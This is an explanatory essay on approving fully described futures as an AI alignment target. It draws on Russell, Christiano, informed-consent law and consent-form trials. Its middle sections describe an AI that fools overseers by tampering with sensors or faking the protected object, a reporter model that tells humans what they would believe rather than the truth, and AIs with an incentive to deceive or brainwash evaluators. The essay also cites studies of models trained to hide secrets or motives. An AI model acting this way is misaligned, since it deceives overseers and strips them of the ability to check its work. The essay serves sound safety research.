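# Approval of fully described futures as an alignment target, given the limits of human comprehension

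## What the approval test asks, and who has proposed it

The approval test is one proposal for what a powerful AI system should try to bring about. Under the test, a future is acceptable if people approve of it after reading or hearing a full description. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want. It resembles medical consent and philosophical theories that equate a person's good with what that person would want if fully informed. Its main difficulty is that people have limited time, memory and knowledge, while a complete description of a future could be longer than anyone could read.

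Suppose an AI system works out a plan for a country's next fifty years. The plan covers energy, work, schools, elder care, and how many public decisions the AI will have taken over by year thirty. Voters receive a sixty-page description of the plan, and 62 percent approve it in a referendum. Should the AI go ahead? A supporter could say that the voters saw the future and chose it. A sceptic would want to know who wrote the description, how many voters read past page five, whether those who did could answer a question about year thirty, and which other plans the AI rejected before offering this one.

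### Targets, training signals and oversight

An alignment target is what the designers of an AI system want it to bring about or aim at, not the method they use to make it do so. Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, describes three steps for making one. Someone starts with a high-level idea, such as helpfulness, then writes a detailed specification that outsiders can read and argue about, and finally turns the specification into a trainable encoding, meaning data and instructions that a training process can use.

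One of his examples is an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic. The idea was that it should be helpful and harmless, and the company wrote no specification. For the encoding, the company paid crowd workers to rate the assistant's replies and used the ratings to build "preference models" that scored it during training.

Those ratings are approvals of a kind, but they differ from the approval test because a crowd worker who prefers one reply to another has not looked at a future and has no view on one. The worker's preference is a training signal, which pushes the system's behaviour in a direction. Oversight of single actions also differs from the approval test. A ministry could approve ten thousand sensible-looking measures, one at a time, and end up with a country that its voters would have refused if anyone had shown it to them whole.

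The approval test is still mostly an idea by Juggins's recipe. A specification would have to state who votes, how long the description is, how much time voters have to read it, and what majority is required. Juggins also argues that the power in any such system lies with the process that sets the target. Whoever decides those details for the fifty-year plan has considerable influence over the result before anyone votes.

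### The chain from a future to permission

In the approval test, a particular reader reads D(f), a description of a future f, and gives a verdict V based on what they understand from it, U(D(f)). Some rule then determines whether that verdict allows the AI to go ahead or requires it to stop.

f → D(f) → U(D(f)) → V → authority

The reader never judges f. What they judge is U(D(f)), their own partial picture of somebody's account of it, and the test works only if approval of that picture tells us something about f. For that, something has to hold at each arrow:

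1. From the future to the description. The description must be true of what the plan would bring about. It must also be full, in the sense that it leaves out nothing that would change the judge's verdict. (The judge is the person or group whose approval counts, whether real or imagined.) A fifty-year plan could lead to many different futures, so an honest description has to include probabilities too.

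2. From the description to the reader's understanding. The reader must take in enough to be able to use it. Turning all the pages does not guarantee this, and neither does feeling well informed.

3. From understanding to verdict. The verdict must come from what the reader understood together with what the reader cares about. Pressure breaks this link. So does a text that works by changing what the reader wants.

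4. From verdict to authority. There must be some reason why this verdict permits this action, including towards the 38 percent who voted no and the people who had no vote.

Success at one link does not make up for failure at another. If the description is false, a reader who understands every word of it still approves of a future that will not happen. How f was chosen also matters, and that happens before the first link. Searching a billion plans for the one most likely to win a vote is different from drawing up a decent plan and then asking for approval.

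### Approval by real people

The referendum is the most literal version of the test because real people judge an actual description. The closest existing practice is much smaller in scale. Juggins quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed and commented on model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The participants were also judging chatbot rules, which a person can read in one sitting and test on examples.

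Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, has suggested a more ambitious scheme, which Juggins also describes. Small groups of randomly chosen citizens would study a value question with help from experts and AI, debate it and decide. Developers would then train a language model on the recorded deliberations and use it to simulate new groups on millions of further questions. The citizens' decisions would express real approval, but the simulations would only predict what people would have approved of, since no real citizens would deliberate on those further questions.

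### Russell's two films

Hypothetical approval is the more common form in the literature because it avoids the problem that no real person could sit through the description. The best-known case is in *Human Compatible* (2019), where Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks the reader to imagine two films, each showing a future life the reader might lead "in sufficient detail and breadth" to amount to a virtual experience. He claims that after watching both, the reader could say which they prefer, or that they are indifferent.

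Russell uses the films only to define what a preference is, and he says outright that the thought experiment is impossible to carry out. The machines he wants to build would start out uncertain about people's preferences and learn about them from behaviour. The films define what the machines are trying to learn. In real choices, people get only brief summaries of their options, as when a careers counsellor offers a school-leaver "librarian" or "coal miner". She may not know how she feels about coal dust compared with book dust, how she would make the best of either career, or whether the local mine will last. The films would resolve all these doubts. Russell thinks a clear preference would often emerge long before either film was complete, but he grants that a plot summary might not be enough to tell someone which one they would prefer.

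This set-up is very generous because it removes the gap in the chain between D(f) and U(D(f)). The film amounts to an experience, so the viewer lives through the content and has nothing left to decode. Russell can assume this because he needs only that an answer exists. The assumption is much less helpful to anyone who has to get the answer from a voter with sixty pages to read and a free evening.

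The films also produce a ranking, but the approval test needs a yes or a no. A viewer can prefer one of two lives while finding both dreadful, and somebody has to choose which two to show. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, raises the related worry that so many lives are open to one person that neither the person nor any computer could compare them all in full physical detail. Something has to reduce and simplify the options, and the summary raises the question of where that abstraction should start. Russell would probably agree that there are too many lives to compare. He calculates that the fastest computer physics allows, running for a year, could list every possible sequence of English words only up to a length of eleven words, while a human life contains some twenty trillion motor actions.

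He also makes a weaker claim that is easier to believe, which is that to avoid catastrophe, it is enough that adults can recognise a catastrophic future "when it is spelled out in great detail". Read this way, the test only has to rule out terrible futures, not find the best one. The judge then needs far less ability to compare futures, but still has to receive a detailed description that includes whatever makes the future terrible.

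Other writers would improve the judge instead of the description of the future. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew what the AI knew and could think as fast as it could.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made single actions the thing to approve of. In *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, a reference site for alignment ideas, he describes a human called Hugh and an artificial agent called Arthur. For each available action a, Arthur estimates the rating r(a) that Hugh would give the action "if he considered it at length". Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

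a* = argmax E[r(a)]

Hugh usually doesn't rate Arthur's actions himself. He can be away while Arthur predicts what he would have said, and one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. To show how the prediction might work, Christiano supposes that Arthur contains a system able to assign a probability to any sentence in plain language. Arthur uses that system to predict what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give an action if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur repeats this for every action and takes the one with the highest predicted score. The condition that Hugh understands the situation is important because it assumes comprehension. Arthur has to guess what a well-informed Hugh would think, though the real Hugh may never have been that well informed.

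The way Hugh rates actions also matters. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to mark down risky behaviour, or to let the ratings reflect how good or bad the outcomes are. For example, if a safe crossing earns 1, a collapse earns 0, and the long way round earns 0.995, Arthur takes the long way. A yes-or-no referendum has the same weakness as Hugh's first scheme, because an AI that maximises the chance of a yes ignores how bad things would be if the informed answer were no.

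Christiano compares this design with goal-directed behaviour, in which a machine has an objective and does whatever serves it. He prefers approval partly for a reason that applies directly to the fifty-year plan: evaluating outcomes requires an overseer who could, at least in principle, evaluate "the entire future of the universe". He thinks this is impractical overkill for the agents people will build in the near future, and considers it more realistic to start with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthen both together. He also wants to avoid locking in mistakes. A machine with the wrong goal may never correct it, whereas an approval-directed agent will look for flaws in its own design if Hugh wants it to. Finally, he expects errors to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur will make little effort and someone will notice, but a machine with a slightly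 wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem.

Arthur acts only on what looks good to both it and Hugh, so its decisions can be only as good as the less capable of the two allows. A chess program of this kind would play the moves Hugh thinks are good. Christiano answers that the imagined Hugh can have far more time than the real one, along with computers and assistants (later work calls such help amplified oversight). Hugh can also judge smaller things, such as which line of play the program should explore next, and billions of small, well-judged decisions could add up to a system much smarter than he is. Christiano does not want the imagined reflection to run too long, because long thought might change Hugh's priorities, but a few hours at a desk seems safe to him. He contrasts this with his 2012 proposal, which involved "a truly outlandish process of reflection".

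Judging actions only partly spares Hugh from judging futures. Christiano tells Hugh to give the higher rating to the action he expects to have better consequences, so Hugh still needs some idea of what will follow, and he has to imagine it himself instead of reading a description. In another essay on Arbital, Christiano singles out "keeping humans up to speed" as a research problem shared by agents of this general type.

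In *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes likes the idea but distrusts Christiano's way of building it. He takes up a distinction from Abram Demski. An AI that tries to maximise a human's evaluation has a reason to deceive or brainwash the human, but an AI that submits its plans to the human as they are now does not, because someone who has not yet been brainwashed would disapprove of a plan to brainwash people. Byrnes sees two problems. First, an AI considers far too many plans for a person to inspect, perhaps trillions, and describes them using a world-model that people cannot read. A learned stand-in must therefore do the judging, and it may judge plans differently from the person it imitates. Second, the stand-in may not be competent to judge. If the AI is inventing new physics, the stand-in has no useful opinion on a plan whose key terms mean nothing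 to the human it copies. Byrnes takes some encouragement from people who stay honest out of pride, even when a lie would win them the approval of someone they admire, but he says he does not know whether this leads to a solution.

### Why the test attracts people

The approval test is appealing partly because nobody has to settle first whether a good life consists of pleasure, achievement or obedience to God. The AI has to describe the outcome, and people judge its value. Arbital's *Total alignment* describes the alternative, an AI that can itself work out the exact value of any well-described outcome. To make such an AI, somebody would have to build everything that matters into it.

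The approval test also looks respectful. In *Human-Compatible AI*, the magazine editor Nathan Gardels reports objecting to Russell that no single conception of the good life suits all peoples. Russell replied that nobody he knew of in alignment thought otherwise. His machines would learn to predict which life each person would prefer, using billions of different models if necessary. But Russell added that your right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief that you must die. Most people will agree with that ranking, but it does not come from asking each person which future they prefer. When people's verdicts conflict, the rule for combining them relies on some theory of value.

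*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how most of the field treats alignment as satisfying human preferences, and lists known problems with this approach, including that preferences are hard to infer from behaviour and that they change. The approval test avoids some of the guesswork by asking people about a described future, but it doesn't address the problem of changing preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that, because preferences can change, defining alignment as satisfying the preferences people express cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they come to want. A 62 percent yes could come from either system.

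### Informed consent

Medicine and research on human subjects have the longest experience with this kind of test, in the form of informed consent. Informed consent is usually said to have four elements: capacity, disclosure, understanding, and voluntariness. A patient deciding about a knee replacement must be able to reason about the choice, which she might not be if she were delirious. The surgeon must tell her what the operation is for, what could go wrong, and what the alternatives are, including leaving the knee alone. She must understand what the surgeon tells her, and she must decide freely, without her family bullying her into it. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which came out of the trial of Nazi doctors, already contained all four elements.

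The elements of informed consent fit the chain closely. Disclosure corresponds to D(f) and understanding to U(D(f)), while capacity and voluntariness are conditions for the verdict to be the patient's own. The stakes and the evidence differ a great deal. A patient who agrees to a knee replacement consents only for her own body, and her surgeon can tell her how a very large number of earlier replacements turned out. No one has a record of completed fifty-year plans to consult.

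Medicine has practical experience with checking whether people understand what they approve. A patient who signs a form she does not understand has not given informed consent. Researchers have therefore studied how often this happens, usually by asking people questions about the form in front of them.

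## Deciding what the description says and whether it is true

When a patient answers questions about a consent form, someone has already chosen what the form includes. No one has yet written such a form for the fifty-year plan, and a literally full description would be far too long to read.

Suppose the description covers a fifty-year plan for the whole world and includes 1,000 words about each of its 8 billion people. That is twenty words per person per year, with nothing on forests, laws or anybody born after the plan begins, yet it comes to 8 trillion words. Someone who reads 225 words a minute for eight hours every day gets through 108,000 words a day and would need about 200,000 years to finish. In fifty years, they would read about 2 billion words. To be readable in that time, the description would have to be cut to 1/4,000 of its length, or about a quarter of a word per person.

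Limiting the description to one country doesn't help much. At 1,000 words per person, a description of a country of 50 million would take nearly 1,300 years to read at eight hours a day. The voters received sixty pages, which take 80 minutes to read at 300 words a page. The country's description would be about 2.8 million times as long.

Most of the missing words would be repetitive. One sentence can report that 99.9 percent of 50 million people will have reliable electricity, without a separate statement for each person. But that sentence omits whether the other 50,000 are scattered at random or all live in one valley. A voter might care a good deal about that difference, so somebody has to decide which of these details to keep.

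### What doctors have to disclose

Courts have spent decades on a smaller version of this problem, deciding what a doctor must tell a patient before treatment. Lawyers call a risk "material" if it is important enough that the patient should be told.

Under the professional standard, doctors decide what is material. In *Bolam* (1957), an English judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. In 1985 Lord Diplock, in the House of Lords, wanted to apply this rule to warnings as well. He thought the only effect an unrequested warning could have, if any, was to put the patient off a treatment her doctor believed was good for her.

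An American federal court had already rejected the professional standard in *Canterbury v Spence*, a 1972 case about a spinal operation. The judges doubted that doctors had any shared custom about disclosure, and worried that courts would mistake its absence for an agreed practice of not telling patients. They also held that the patient has the right to choose her treatment, so the profession cannot decide how much she is told. They instead adopted the reasonable-patient standard, under which a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding on treatment.

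The judges refused to require "full" disclosure, which they considered "prohibitive and unrealistic". A doctor can skip risks everybody knows about, such as infection after an operation, but a very small chance of death may still be material.

The particular-patient standard adds whatever the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to this patient. In the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), the risk was blindness in the patient's only seeing eye. The UK Supreme Court adopted the reasonable-patient standard with this addition in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery's doctor had not warned her of a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The Scottish courts had concentrated on the much smaller risk of serious injury to the baby. The Supreme Court held that the doctor should have discussed the larger risk and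 the alternative of a caesarean section. It added that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it also depends on how the harm would affect this patient's life and what alternatives she has.

### The same standards for a country's future

Suppose the fifty-year plan includes a 2 percent chance that the power grid fails for a month one winter, an AI that decides who gets a place in a care home, and the closure of a rural railway line. Which of these belong in the sixty pages?

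The professional standard is hard to apply here because no profession does this work. Nobody has described fifty-year futures to voters and then seen which omissions the voters regretted. If planners or AI companies set the standard, they will also have Lord Diplock's reason for not mentioning a risk, since they have concluded that the plan is good and a paragraph on the grid can only lose votes. Experts would still supply the facts, as in *Canterbury*, where the judges left medical facts to medical witnesses but let anyone testify on whether a risk would matter to a patient. Engineers would estimate the chance of a grid failure, and other people would decide whether voters should hear about it.

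The reasonable-patient standard does better. Most voters would want to know about the grid and the care homes, and a describer can work that out without studying individual voters. It is harder to decide whether to include the railway, because voters are not in roughly similar positions, as patients facing the same operation are. A reasonable person in a village at the end of the line may care about little else, while one in the capital will not care about it.

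Applying the particular-patient standard to every voter in one shared text would again make the text too long to read. If each of 40 million voters has one special concern that takes 50 words to address, the text runs to 2 billion words, or fifty years of reading. Personal versions would be short enough, but voters would then be approving different documents, and a describer with information about each voter's concerns could use it to choose what to play down for them. The least bad arrangement is probably a common text written for the reasonable voter, plus a public, searchable archive where the villager can look up the railway.

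### Knowing the verdict in advance

All this assumes that the describer can tell what matters. An omitted fact x belongs in a full description D if it would change the judge's verdict:

V(U(D + x)) ≠ V(U(D))

To apply this rule, the describer has to predict what the judge would say with and without x. Unless it can do this for every x, it can't tell whether its description is full, but if it can, it has already predicted the informed verdict and hardly needs the vote. The *Canterbury* judges noticed the same circularity in medicine. They wrote that a doctor would ideally mention every risk that the patient herself would consider significant, but that this would force the doctor to second-guess a patient "whose ideas on materiality could hardly be known to the physician".

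Checking facts one at a time isn't enough either, because some matter only in combination. Voters might accept an AI that allocates care-home places and an AI that hears appeals against those decisions, but object if they learned that the same AI does both. Fifty omitted facts have about a quadrillion (2^50) possible combinations, which is too many for people to check one by one.

Courts partly avoid this circle by using a weaker test. A doctor must disclose a risk if the patient would be likely to attach significance to it, even if knowing about it would not change her mind. In *Canterbury*, the judges considered whether she would have refused the treatment only when deciding whether the doctor's silence had caused her injury. Even then, they asked what a prudent person in her position would have done, because the patient's own answer would be a guess, coloured by the harm she had suffered.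 Similarly, under American securities law, a fact omitted before a shareholder vote can be material without proof that it would have changed anyone's vote. It is much easier to predict what people will care about than how they will vote, and a describer can ask them beforehand what matters to them, as some writers of consent forms have done with patients. But this test makes the description longer, because it includes many facts that would not have changed the result.

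Alternatively, voters could start with the sixty pages and ask an AI for anything further, so that nobody has to read the 8 trillion words or guess in advance which of them each voter needs. Lord Diplock relied on something similar when he said that a doctor would no doubt answer a patient's questions. The judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* called this reliance on questions "profoundly unsatisfactory". Patients may not know that there is anything to ask about, so those who know least, and most need the information, are least likely to get it. Many are also too intimidated to ask.

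Pooling voters' questions would help with ignorance. If one voter in a thousand would think to ask about a certain matter, a random panel of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, and everyone else could read the answer. Pooling would not catch matters that occur to nobody, and these could well exist if the AI's plan relies on science or institutions that people have never heard of. A sensible voter would therefore also ask an open-ended question, such as "Is there anything in this plan that I would object to if I knew about it?", though this relies on the AI answering honestly.

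### The diamond and the camera

An AI might predict a future accurately and still present a false picture of it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building in which an AI operates locks, sensors and other machinery to protect a diamond. The main part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the footage from a camera so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for the actions that lead to the best-rated video. The actions may be far too complicated for people to follow, but people only have to recognise a video in which the diamond is still on its pedestal.

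Some sequences of actions produce that video without protecting the diamond. The AI might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a robber has taken the real one. The predictor's forecast of the video is correct in these cases. To get it right, the predictor must somewhere have taken account of the tampering. Christiano and his co-authors use the term "latent knowledge" for information like this, which the model uses but doesn't show in the picture it outputs.

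For the fifty-year plan, statistics would mostly take the place of the cameras. Suppose the AI predicts that in year thirty, 94 percent of care-home residents will be recorded as content in a survey. The figure may be exactly right because staff will by then be filling in the forms for residents. A voter who reads this accurate prediction in the description would learn almost nothing about the care homes.

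More cameras or surveys would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues support adding them but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool all the sensors. They also think people would be in an unstable position if they had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They would rather extract the predictor's knowledge directly.

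### Two kinds of reporter

The proposal would give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which draws on the same internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and anyone watching can tell what happened, in the hope that it would also answer correctly in hard cases.

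Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor knows, in human terms, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. To make the difference exact, Christiano and his co-authors suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and sets the human variable to match. The human simulator ignores the predictor's information about the room and calculates what the human would conclude from the video and the actions alone.

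In every easy case, the human's conclusion is correct, so the two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, and nobody can label those cases. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it copies their mistakes. If asked whether the care-home residents are content, a direct translator would answer no, and a human simulator would answer yes, because 94 percent of the residents say they are.

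Better training data only partly helps. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose a human could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer gives an answer that contradicts the label, so training penalizes it, as the trainers intend. But a reporter that copies an extremely thorough human, one who checks all hundred, gets everything right in training and still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands. Using AI helpers to teach people more physics moves the problem to attacks that rely on physics they still don't understand. Christiano and his co-authors argue that training a network may remain a more efficient way of acquiring knowledge than explaining things to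 people, in which case the predictor will continue to know things that people don't.

The predictor's most accurate model of the room might also contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, so a person given the whole model would not know where to look. Christiano and his co-authors limit themselves to questions with clear factual answers, and leave some of the harder judgements to later, better-informed people. But voters would want to ask whether their mothers will be lonely or whether the government will still listen to them. A translator would have to find loneliness in the predictor's model, which looks much harder than finding a diamond.

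### Work in 2025 and 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since turned the argument into theorems. They separate truthfulness, which means giving the correct answer, from honesty, which means giving the answer that the model itself considers most probable:

y* = argmax P(Y = y | what the model observes)

Here P stands for the model's own beliefs, so an honest model can be wrong. The first theorem shows that in suitable environments, a model that is capable enough and has enough information to get the answer right is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding correct answers also rewards honesty. Problems arise when the evaluator giving the rewards cannot tell what is true. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs optimally ends up simulating the evaluator. If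 the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training based only on behaviour may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is, so ordinary training might still produce honest models most of the time. It covers only methods that choose between models by their behaviour, not methods that look inside the model. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and AI share the same set of variables, so they set aside the diamond-free model of the room. Their definition of honesty would also need to change for the fifty-year plan. If the model gives the grid a 40 percent chance of collapse, the most probable answer is "no collapse", but voters need to know about the 40 percent chance.

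*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probability a model gives when asked once with an estimate of its belief drawn from many of its responses. For the best models, the single answer captures over 90 percent of the fuller estimate's predictive performance, and for weak models much less. This is somewhat encouraging, because good models seem to give probabilities that fit the rest of their behaviour. But a human simulator could do the same if it simulated the same human in every response.

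Researchers have also tried to get true answers without reliable human labels. One approach trains a model on easy questions in the hope that it will also answer hard ones correctly, while another looks for a set of answers that fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) takes the second approach and reports a clear case where it fails. The method had to pick the better of two poems without being told that "better" meant the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than chance because nothing in the model connected the sun with quality.

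A more worrying failure is that a method finds something other than truth and gives no sign of it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on public statements, including politicians', that were labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When they asked which statements were factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched political leaning better than accuracy. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. The first test used a small model from 2024, and larger ones may do better. But Canavan and colleagues point out that where nobody has the correct answers, a failure can stay hidden until it does serious damage. This concern applies to a description of a country's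 future, which would have plenty of political content and no known correct answers to check it against.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tells a model during training how good its evaluator is, and afterwards tells it that the evaluator is ideal. In one experiment, a model checked users' answers to one-digit sums and was often rewarded for agreeing with wrong ones. After ordinary training, it accepted 47.9 percent of wrong answers. With the evaluator labels, it accepted an average of 21.6 percent over nine runs, although in three of them it kept the habit of agreeing with wrong answers. The method suits the two-reporter problem well, but everyone can check a one-digit sum. Nobody knows yet whether telling a model that its evaluator is ideal would lead it to report the truth about year thirty.

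Other researchers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They test their methods on models trained to hide a known secret. The test models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) conceal facts such as a secret word or the user's gender. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that answer questions about another model's activations, much as a reporter would. These oracles beat the other activation-reading methods on every secret-keeping test, and on two of three tasks they matched or beat the best methods that use only the model's text. Further training can make such oracles worse, though. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that an oracle trained on activations from secret-keeping models can develop a blind spot for particular concepts.

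Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for describing a model's activations in text without questions or labels. One copy of the model turns an activation into a paragraph, another tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. On 26 percent of problems in a common coding benchmark, the paragraphs indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested. In a separate experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden motive and had an AI auditor look for it. The method raised the auditor's success rate from less than 3 percent to between 12 and 15 percent, so the auditor still missed the motive in at least 85 percent of attempts.

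The paragraphs sometimes contain false details, such as phrases that never appeared in the text the model was reading. An inspector can catch those by checking the text. There is no similar check for a false statement about what the model believes, because nobody can observe the belief itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and therefore test such statements indirectly. For example, they check whether the signs of suspicion become rarer when they make a test scenario more realistic, and find that they do.

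Another response is to build the predictor so that it is less likely to imitate people. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting the training text so that most of it records only that a certain person claimed something on a certain date. The predictor would separately assign a probability to the claim being true. A voter could then ask how likely it is that care-home residents are lonely and get an estimate of that probability, rather than a prediction of what someone would write about them. So far, Bengio and colleagues have only listed requirements for the rewriting method. They also promise only that the predictor will approach the best estimate its data allow, which may be wrong. Even if the predictor's answers were honest, a describer could still mislead people by choosing which true answers to print.

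In 2021, Christiano and his co-authors at the Alignment Research Center hoped that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards a solution, or at least understand clearly why the problem was hard. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director says its current agenda is to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and use them to detect misalignment. He calls this agenda "an ambitious bet".

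## Choosing length and wording: trials of shorter disclosures

Suppose the sixty-page description of the fifty-year plan (about 18,000 words) is accurate and its contents are well chosen. Voters might understand the plan better if the describer cut the description to thirty pages, or kept all sixty and used plainer sentences. Nobody seems to have tested this with descriptions of whole futures, but medical researchers have run many randomised trials of consent forms. Some people get a standard form, others get a shorter or plainer one, and everybody answers the same questions.

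Standard consent forms could be much shorter. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) report in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* that the forms for late-stage COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged more than 8,000 words. Ethics committees often require their own standard paragraphs, which average 463 words. A typical form is also written at an eleventh-grade reading level (ages sixteen to seventeen), while 54 percent of American adults read below the sixth-grade level.

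A short form can also be hard to read. According to *Readability of health research informed consent forms*, the median research consent form in Tanzania has three pages (six for clinical trials), yet 89 percent of the forms are above an eighth-grade reading level.

These grades come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text that averages 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 11.1. Reducing those averages to 12 and 1.4 lowers the grade to 5.6. The formula doesn't measure layout, the order of topics, or the reader's knowledge of the subject. "The AI hears all appeals" scores at about third-grade level, but a voter could still fail to see why it matters.

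### Three forms for one stroke trial

Emanuel and colleagues started with a 21-page form that Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a real trial of a stroke-prevention drug. They made a medium-length form by removing repetition, shortening the sentences, putting the risks in tables and adding timelines of clinic visits. A health-information firm then simplified the wording further, for example by changing "reimbursed" to "getting paid back". They based the short form on a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had drafted in 2024.

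They randomly assigned 334 American adults to one of the three forms and asked them to imagine being a patient considering joining the trial. The sample included extra people with little schooling and extra people from ethnic minorities. Participants read the form online, with a timer on each page to encourage them to read it all, and could not go back. They then answered 14 questions from memory.

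| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Reading grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Readers | 103 | 107 | 124 |
| Average score on the 14 questions | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Could name the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Knew how randomisation worked | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
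| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |

The medium form did better than the long one (p < 0.001) and the short one (p = 0.006). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two forms worked equally well. The trial gives no reason to think that the long form is better or worse than the short one (p = 0.62), although the long form has five times as many words.

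Readers' reports of how well informed they felt hardly varied. In the long-form group, 93.2 percent felt well informed, yet 68.9 percent could not name the drug's most common risk. At least 62 percent of the group must therefore have felt well informed without knowing that risk. Voters asked in a referendum whether they felt informed would probably say yes, whichever description they had read.

### Length, wording and content

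The medium form is 44 percent shorter than the 7,080-word long form, its reading level is nearly five grades lower, and it has tables and timelines. Any of these differences could account for the gain of 13.6 percentage points, so the gain doesn't show that 7,080 words are too many. To find out which mattered, the researchers would have needed to test at least one more form, such as a 7,000-word text in sixth-grade English with the same tables. If its readers had also scored 79 percent, length would not explain the gain.

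The medium and short forms are easier to compare because their reading levels are close and both have tables and timelines. They differ mainly in length, with the short form having 65 percent fewer words. The medium form scored ten points higher. The obvious explanation is that the short form omitted or shortened explanations that readers needed. This also fits the tie between the long and short forms, because the short form's plainer wording may have made up for its missing content.

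Only 14.5 percent of people who read the short form wanted more information about the study's procedures, compared with 9.3 percent for the medium form and 2.9 percent for the long one. Readers may not report that a description left something out, so asking them whether it told them enough is a risky way to choose its length.

Emanuel and colleagues credit the plain language, tables and timelines more than the length. But the participants in their trial were not patients, had no real decision to make, and had nobody to answer their questions. They also took the test from memory, which may measure recall more than understanding, and a voter could keep the sixty pages open while deciding.

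The researchers also did not pre-register the trial, meaning they did not publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting the data. The trial began before the journal finalised its rule requiring pre-registration. Pre-registration would have been useful because the researchers had written the medium form themselves and expected it to do best. They did not adjust the results on individual questions for the number of questions, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the 37-point gap on the most common risk is too large for that.

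### Large cuts that made no difference

The largest trial of a shorter form involved patients with a real decision to make. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) took place within START, an international study of whether people with HIV should begin treatment at once or wait. In the trial, 77 clinics used the standard form of 5,927 words and another 77 used a concise form of 1,821 words, almost 70 percent shorter. The researchers randomised whole clinics so that staff would not have to use two forms. They surveyed 4,229 people just after they signed.

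The main question was how the researchers would decide who started treatment early, and the right answer was a random method, like flipping a coin. With the standard form, 82.0 percent got it right, compared with 80.2 percent with the concise form. About one person in five had therefore joined a randomised trial without knowing that chance would decide whether they started treatment early. The median score on the full set of 16 questions was 13 in both groups. Fewer readers of the concise form found it too long (10.7 percent against 19.2 percent), but nearly 99 percent of both groups were satisfied with how they had learned about the study.

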